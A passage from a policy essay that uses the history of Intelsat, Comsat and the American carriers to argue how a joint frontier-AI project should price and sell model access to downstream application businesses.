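Giving the weights to more than five companies would also create more places to steal them from. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's article gave an example with invented numbers, in which a hacker with a 50% chance of breaking into a single project has only a 33% chance against each of three projects, but a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and good security might make all the numbers much smaller. Someone replied that the US government could probably protect two to five projects very strongly. Davidson wants more than five companies, so his plan might need more security than its defenders expect to be available.

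Lawrence is more optimistic about security with many competitors. The three largest American mobile networks together handle thousands of law enforcement requests a day, because Congress wrote detailed rules and both the networks and law enforcement invested in the staff and systems to follow them. This suggests that competing companies can cooperate with the police too. But the comparison doesn't extend to the theft of model weights, which can't be recovered, while a telephone company that mishandles a request can do better next time.

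Extra training creates a separate safety problem. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* for a presumption against publishing frontier weights without an independent evaluation. They warn that people could remove the safeguards and that further training can give a model abilities that earlier tests did not reveal. Supervising a few licensed companies would deal with much of the deliberate misuse, but not with the problem of new abilities, because the companies' purpose would be to improve the model. Someone would have to test each company's version for catastrophic risks before it went on sale, in addition to the project's test of the base model.

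A safer arrangement would keep the weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and let companies train their own versions there. Cursor did something similar when it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks. Larkfield would have to send its settled claims to one of these data centres, so its operator should not be allowed to sell applications either.

### When the builder is a private company

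Zelikow and colleagues doubt that governments could match private companies' money, staff and experience. They propose a partnership in which companies assess AI threats for a group of allied governments, and they would rather help those companies prosper than nationalise them. In return, the companies might accept duties like those of common carriers, such as railways, which must serve the public on fair terms. Companies given a special role and public support should not be able to use them to gain an unfair commercial advantage. The essay notes that American governments used to prevent this by limiting vertical integration, or horizontal integration, in which competitors combine, but it doesn't specify which limits AI companies should face.

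The same principle would apply to the contractor that built a joint project's models. A strict separation would make Anthropic give up Claude Code, or OpenAI give up ChatGPT, to win the contract, so the best developer might refuse to bid. Legal separation on the Openreach model would be easier to accept. The contractor would put its work for the project into a company with its own board, staff and computers, and its product teams would get models and technical information at the same time as everyone else. Zelikow and colleagues warn that separate subsidiaries are expensive and complicate management, but those burdens seem reasonable for a company with a monopoly contract. Governments should still keep the power to order a full split, since Ofcom had more influence over BT while a break-up remained possible.

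Lawrence worries about app stores and restrictive licences, which could limit AI applications as the attachment ban limited telephone equipment. He suggests that standard interfaces might protect application businesses even when few companies make models. In Davidson's plan, a standard interface would let Larkfield switch suppliers without rewriting its software. If the project sold access directly, Larkfield would have no other supplier to switch to, but a published interface would at least stop the contractor from keeping a better one for itself.

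### What a separated supplier would miss

Bell Laboratories gained from working with the engineers who ran the telephone network. Greene kept the Laboratories with Western Electric and the long-distance business partly for that reason, and he required AT&T to continue supporting the local companies' research and engineering until September 1987. A joint project would need a similar transition if it began with a developer that already had products, because the split would separate the people who understood the model from the people who understood its users.

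User feedback would be harder to replace. A project with no users could not learn from their reactions the way Cursor does with Composer. It would have to rely on Larkfield and its competitors, who would hesitate to reveal where their products failed. It could pay them for test tasks that expose a weakness in the model, with the insurers' details removed. This would be slower than having its own users to observe, but it would let Larkfield choose what to share.

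A separated project would also have less reason to improve the model for any particular use. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on improving how well the model reads handwritten claim forms, and this would lead insurers to use another 200 trillion tokens. A project that sold its own claims software at $12 per million tokens could earn $6 per million after downstream and running costs, or $1.2 billion, which is more than the work would cost. A project that sold only access at $5 would earn $3 per million, or $600 million, so it would not do the work. Larkfield and the other claims companies would have to contribute the remaining $400 million, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The project could solve this by collecting a small charge from every claims company and letting them vote on how to spend it.

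Like voice messaging, new features will often sit between the model and the finished product, as a memory of past conversations does now. If the project is barred from offering them, customers could wait years for something that works best inside the model, but if it is allowed to, it could absorb Larkfield's business one feature at a time. An outside panel should decide such cases within a few months, and any feature it approves should be available to every application business through the API on the day it launches.

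## Intelsat, Comsat and the carriers that depended on them

Governments have already run a commercial monopoly somewhat like the proposed AI project. Intelsat, which 11 countries founded in 1964, owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. It left telephone companies and other carriers to sell the finished services, and charged them all the same price for the same kind of use. But American carriers paid well above that price until 1999, because they could buy only through a middleman called Comsat. They could tolerate the mark-up partly because they also owned undersea cables. Customers of a joint AI project would have no comparable alternative to its frontier model.

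### Owners who were also customers

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the FCC that it planned its own satellite system. The government didn't want AT&T to gain another monopoly. It also wanted satellites to serve poor countries as well as the profitable transatlantic routes, according to MacAskill and Hadshar in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 therefore created Comsat, a private company that would set up a worldwide system with other countries. Carriers and the public each got half of Comsat's shares.

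Comsat managed Intelsat's satellites until 1979 and held the American stake. Under the interim agreement of 1964, that stake carried 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win some European support.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in 1973. Each government named a signatory, often its national telephone monopoly, to invest in the system and help run it. Each signatory's share of the investment matched its share of the signatories' total use. If Britain's signatory accounted for 10% of use, it supplied 10% of the capital and received 10% of what Intelsat paid its investors. If Intelsat then overcharged its users by $100 million in total, Britain's signatory would pay $10 million too much as a customer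 and get about $10 million back as an owner.

This protection worked only if Intelsat overcharged everyone. If it had overcharged the British alone, nine-tenths of the money would have gone to other countries. A company that used the satellites without owning a share of Intelsat, such as an American carrier, had no protection except through any Comsat stock it held. MacAskill's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" lets companies buy shares but doesn't tie the shares to use, so Larkfield might recover only a small part of an overcharge through its stake.

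The permanent treaty also made it hard for one country to set prices. No member of Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes. If the board was not unanimous, a decision on charges needed the support of either at least four members with two-thirds of the votes between them or all but three of the members. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States could set access prices by itself, so Larkfield would be better off with Intelsat's actual rules.

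### The same price for the same kind of use

The treaty required Intelsat's charges for each type of use to be "the same for all applicants for space segment capacity for that type of utilization". The space segment was the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, but not the earth stations that customers' calls passed through. The rule also covered carriers from countries outside Intelsat. MacAskill's draft has no such rule.

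A satellite circuit between two small countries therefore cost the same as one between New York and London, where heavy traffic made each circuit cheaper to provide. Cowhey and Aronson (1985) report in *The Great Satellite Shootout* that Intelsat estimated about 60 countries benefited. Critics replied that many countries with little traffic weren't poor, and that differences in cost came mainly from ground equipment. The busiest users also had a reason to leave, because they were paying more than their circuits cost to provide.

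Even with equal charges, customers could pay different amounts per circuit. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the GAO, which investigates government programmes for Congress, explains that Intelsat generally charged less for large orders and long leases. The word "type" left Intelsat even more freedom. In the mid-1980s, the State Department said that when Intelsat leased circuits to new American customers, it routinely defined the service so that no developing country could qualify.

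A joint project could favour its contractor in the same way. It might create a cheap type of access for anyone who ordered a trillion tokens a month for seven years, knowing that only the contractor would. An outside body should therefore decide when two types of access are different enough to justify different prices. Intelsat's signatories decided this among themselves. A customer that wasn't a signatory could complain to them through the board, but the treaty required them only to consider the complaint and express their views.

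### Comsat must sell to carriers

The rule on equal charges applied to Intelsat, not to the companies that resold its circuits. In the United States, a newspaper that wanted a permanent line to London rented it from a carrier such as ITT. For the satellite part, the carrier rented a half-circuit from Comsat, which was the link between an American earth station and the satellite. Comsat paid Intelsat, and the British signatory provided the other half.

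In the spring of 1965, several press agencies, a newspaper, a television network and an airline asked how they could buy directly from Comsat. The FCC (1966) replied that Comsat could legally serve them but would be "primarily a carrier's carrier". Comsat could sell to non-carriers only in exceptional cases, such as when the carriers refused a reasonable request. The government could buy directly only for special needs, such as NASA's Apollo programme.

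The FCC was trying to prevent what would now be called a margin squeeze. Comsat apparently meant to charge carriers and their customers about the same for a leased circuit, which would have left the carriers no margin. The carriers couldn't launch their own satellites because the law had effectively given Comsat a monopoly on American international satellite circuits.

The carriers earned a large part of their income from leased lines, which made up a small part of their traffic. In 1965 customers leased about 200 voice circuits between the United States and other countries, 179 of them for government agencies. The international telegraph companies took in $20.2 million from leased circuits of all kinds that year, and their combined profit before tax was $20.3 million. The lines cost little to run, so losing them could have wiped out nearly all of that profit. The FCC expected the carriers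 to respond by raising prices for everyone who sent telegrams or made ordinary calls.

The FCC had dealt with a similar problem in undersea cables. AT&T had offered the telegraph companies transatlantic voice circuits at the same price it charged their customers. In 1964 the FCC required the carriers to own the next cable jointly, and barred AT&T from future leasing of international lines for combined voice and data.

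Confining Comsat to wholesale was a sensible way to protect the carriers, and Comsat would earn about the same from a circuit whoever rented it. But large users lost the chance to pay less by renting directly from Comsat. The FCC told the carriers to pass on the savings from satellites promptly and threatened to act if they didn't, so customers had to rely on the FCC to enforce this.

Larkfield would welcome a rule that kept the project from selling claims software to insurers. But a rule modelled on the 1966 decision would go too far, because it would also stop an insurer from buying tokens and building its own software. The treaty should bar the project from selling finished products but let anyone who meets its safety conditions buy access to the model.

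### Comsat's mark-up

The carriers had more bargaining power than Larkfield would, because they didn't have to send everything by satellite. In 1982 undersea cables at least 500 miles long had about 44,500 circuits, and Intelsat's satellites over the Atlantic had about 42,300. A carrier that sent a call over its own cable owed Comsat nothing. The carriers would probably have used their cables more, but the FCC made them balance their traffic between cables and satellites.

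Comsat could still add a good deal to Intelsat's charges. *Comparison of Intelsat and Comsat Rates*, an unsigned sheet from 1991, gives monthly prices for three services. The table's last column adds to Intelsat's price the 5.58% surcharge that the FCC later allowed Comsat to collect for its costs as signatory.

| Service | Intelsat's price | Comsat's price | Mark-up | Intelsat's price plus 5.58% |
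|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice circuit, leased by the month | $390 | $610 | 56% | $412 |
| Data circuit, five-year lease | $195 | $275 | 41% | $206 |
| Video channel, seven-year lease | $15,000 | $21,055 | 40% | $15,837 |

The sheet seems to come from PanAmSat's side, a rival satellite company that was suing Comsat, so it may not show typical services. The surcharge also dates from 1999, and Comsat had ordinary selling costs as well as the costs of being a signatory. Comsat's customers later put its average mark-up on voice at over 100%. According to their *Response to COMSAT Arguments*, Comsat said its costs justified the mark-ups but declined the FCC's invitation to provide detailed figures.

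The mark-up added less to the cost of a transatlantic call than its size suggests. Both Intelsat and its critics estimated that large earth stations and local telephone connections made up 90% of that cost. If the satellite link, at Comsat's price, made up the other 10%, removing the 56% mark-up would have cut the cost of the call by less than 4%.

Larkfield is far more exposed to a middleman's markup. In the earlier example, it pays €50 in model fees on each €100 subscription and keeps €30. A 56% markup on those fees would take €28 of what it keeps, leaving €2. MacAskill's draft gives countries the right to buy API access, and a government could easily appoint a national agency to buy it for everyone. The treaty should let companies buy directly from the project instead.

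### The right to launch a rival

Members of Intelsat could set up other satellite systems, but only after consulting it. For domestic services, the consultation covered technical matters such as radio interference. For international public services, members also had to avoid "significant economic harm to the global system of INTELSAT". Intelsat had six months to respond and could only make a recommendation.

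Even Intelsat's consultants thought the criteria for economic harm were muddled. Intelsat approved a European system, apparently because Europe's telephone monopolies said they wouldn't use satellites at all otherwise. It dissuaded Indonesia from using a satellite for a regional news service. By 1985 its board had approved only five regional systems.

In 1983 Orion, a small American company with no satellites and no known customers, challenged Intelsat's monopoly by asking the FCC for permission to carry large companies' internal communications across the Atlantic. Intelsat spent $2 million on lobbying in 1984, and its consultants predicted that losing the monopoly would raise the cost of using its satellites by 15% to 36%. About half of Intelsat's circuits had been idle in the early 1980s, and competition would have left fewer customers to pay for the same satellites.

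President Reagan decided in November 1984 that separate systems were in the national interest. The new companies could not connect to the public telephone network, a restriction that protected most of Intelsat's business. They also needed permission from at least one foreign country and had to complete the consultation. The foreign authority was often an Intelsat signatory and so had a financial interest in refusing. Companies that went through the consultation told the GAO they had to hand over commercially sensitive information, though Comsat denied that any of it was proprietary.

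A joint project would have similar influence if it judged applications to train large models. It might reject a model for reading insurance claims because the model would reduce the project's own revenue, then use the application to learn how to build one itself. The treaty should allow refusals only on safety grounds and keep applications away from anyone who sells access or develops products.

### PanAmSat sues Comsat

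PanAmSat launched the first private international communications satellite outside Intelsat. The company completed the consultations for Britain, Germany, Ireland and several Latin American countries, then sued Comsat under antitrust law. It accused Comsat of joining other signatories in a resolution to boycott competing systems, delaying consultations, and setting prices without regard to cost.

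In *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation* (Newman, 1991), an appeal court ruled that Comsat was immune from antitrust claims over what it did as the American signatory in Intelsat. The 1962 Act required Comsat's activities to be consistent with antitrust law, but the court applied this only to Comsat's work as a carrier. The government instructed Comsat on how to act as signatory, and the court didn't believe that Congress had meant to make Comsat liable for following those instructions. Congress had also created Comsat to share in a monopoly and to help decide how much competition to allow.

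PanAmSat was allowed to rewrite its complaint to cover what Comsat had done as a seller, but it still lost. The Second Circuit's *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Comsat Corporation* (1997) upheld a ruling that PanAmSat could not use the boycott resolution as evidence or demand documents about it, and the trial judge had found the rest of its evidence too weak.

The immunity was reasonable where Comsat was carrying out government instructions. But it also hid evidence of Comsat's motives in its own business, and a joint project's contractor could benefit in the same way. If the contractor sat on a committee that delayed Larkfield's access, Larkfield might not be able to use the committee's records in a case about the contractor's own software. A treaty could limit the contractor's immunity to actions governments had instructed in writing and let a court see the records in confidence.

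Congress later removed most of Comsat's protection in the ORBIT Act of 2000, a law meant to open the satellite market to competition. The Act's clause on Comsat, now in *47 USC 765a*, is headed "Generally not immunized".

### What competition did to prices

Intelsat cut its rates a dozen times in its first 20 years, before it faced much competition from other satellites. Better technology helped, as its first satellite had 240 circuits and the Intelsat V satellites of the 1980s had 12,000 each. Some of the cuts would therefore have come even without rivals.

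In telephony, the strongest competition came from fibre-optic cables, which gave clearer calls without the half-second delay of a satellite. They reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. According to a broker's report filed with the *Comparison of Intelsat and Comsat Rates*, Comsat was already cutting its prices in 1990. In the third quarter, the cuts reduced its international revenue by $9 million, or about 11%, to $74.1 million. Comsat still made an operating profit of $27.2 million on that revenue, so its old prices had been well above cost.

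Television developed differently because the American government restricted rival satellites less in that market. By 1996 broadcasters could usually choose between several systems to send programmes within a region, but Intelsat still dominated transmissions across oceans. The GAO could not get usable data on prices and costs, so it looked at how many suppliers there were and how easily new ones could enter. Its findings therefore show where customers had a choice but not how much they saved.

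Intelsat charged all its customers equally. Forethought explains that competition in rich countries forced it to lower its prices, and the rule against discrimination meant that poor countries got the lower prices too. This helped customers who had no alternative to Intelsat.

Larkfield couldn't count on this, because an equal price helps captive customers only if they buy the same thing as customers who can leave. Smaller permitted models would put some pressure on the price of the project's basic models, but the project could treat access to its frontier model as a different type of use and keep that price high.

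### Direct access, 35 years later

Other countries let carriers bypass their signatories much sooner than the United States did. By 1985 Britain allowed both British Telecom and its competitor Mercury to deal directly with Intelsat, and Intelsat was hinting that American carriers should be able to as well. In 1992 Intelsat wrote procedures for selling to companies that weren't signatories.

American carriers had to wait for direct access to Intelsat until the FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999), by which time 94 other countries allowed it. From 6 December 1999, American carriers and other users could buy international capacity directly from Intelsat at the rates its signatories paid, plus Comsat's surcharge. They didn't have to invest in Intelsat and got no votes in it. Comsat would still earn a return of between 14% and 18% on its stake, by the FCC's estimate.

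The FCC expected savings of 10% to 71% off Comsat's prices. At 71%, Comsat's price would be more than three times the direct price. Though the range is very wide, these estimates are better evidence than the 1991 sheet that customers had paid more because of Comsat's position.

Carriers with long-term contracts could not benefit from direct access immediately, because the FCC would not let them renegotiate or take over the satellite capacity that Comsat was holding for them. The ORBIT Act made direct access a legal right and required the FCC to intervene if customers had too little opportunity to use it. But the Act did not change existing contracts, according to the FCC's *Common carrier services*. MCI's owner, WorldCom (2002), complained that Comsat's control of the American market for Intelsat services was still denying carriers most of the benefits.

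WorldCom wanted lower prices, so its complaint was not impartial, but the problem is real. A right to buy from the supplier is of little use if a reseller has already reserved the supply. If Larkfield began by buying through a reseller, it would need the right to leave on reasonable notice and take its share of the reserved computing capacity with it.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Forethought attributes this to competition and to the end of the Cold War, during which the United States had a political reason to support the system. Governments kept a small organisation to make sure that the company keeps following a set of core principles, as the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) requires. A joint project's treaty should provide for such supervision from the beginning, because governments might sell the project or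 hand its commercial rights to the contractor, and Larkfield's rights should survive either transfer.

Intelsat also took over the business of Comsat, its old middleman. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2002) covers the transfer of Comsat's earth-station licences and international service authorisations from Comsat and its owner, Lockheed Martin, to Intelsat. Carriers had less to fear from this than they would have in 1966, because by 2002 they could use fibre-optic cables on most of the important routes.

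### A model for the owners

MacAskill and Hadshar use Intelsat to argue that several governments can build an important commercial technology together, and that both the United States and its allies can gain from doing so. The history supports them, since Intelsat covered the world within five years of its founding and had a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade. But they focus mainly on what member governments got and say little about the companies that bought capacity without owning any of it.

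The paper discusses several differences between satellites and AI, including the greater military importance of AI and the larger sums at stake, but others matter more to Larkfield. Most of Intelsat's customers outside the United States were also its owners. They helped set its charges and earned a return from them. Many also had a monopoly at home, so they could pass the charges on to callers, and many added enormous mark-ups. Their success is poor evidence that a company like Larkfield, which has competitors and no say in its supplier's charges, would do well.

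The American carriers are a better comparison, but they didn't have to worry that satellites would replace them. Satellites relayed calls, while the carriers found customers, billed them and connected them to the local network, so the FCC could draw a fairly clear line between Comsat's business and the carriers'. A general model already does much of the work inside Larkfield's software, and each new version may do more, so a ban on finished products would need regular review.

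Competition from cables makes the biggest difference. In 1998 the FCC stopped regulating Comsat's rates in markets that brought in about 92% of its Intelsat revenue, because it considered those markets competitive. It continued to regulate Comsat's prices in the markets that brought in the other 8%, because customers there had too little choice (FCC 1999). With competing frontier models banned, nearly all of the project's frontier business would resemble that 8%, and Larkfield would need price regulation for as long as the ban lasted.

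MacAskill and Hadshar also recommend starting with an interim agreement among a few countries, as Intelsat did, because it is quicker to negotiate. The United States accepted less influence over Intelsat later in exchange for early control. An interim agreement may suit governments, but it is risky for companies that depend on the project. Intelsat's members replaced theirs within nine years, while American carriers waited 35 years for the right to buy directly from Intelsat. Larkfield should ask for direct access at an equal, regulated price in the first agreement, however short that agreement is.
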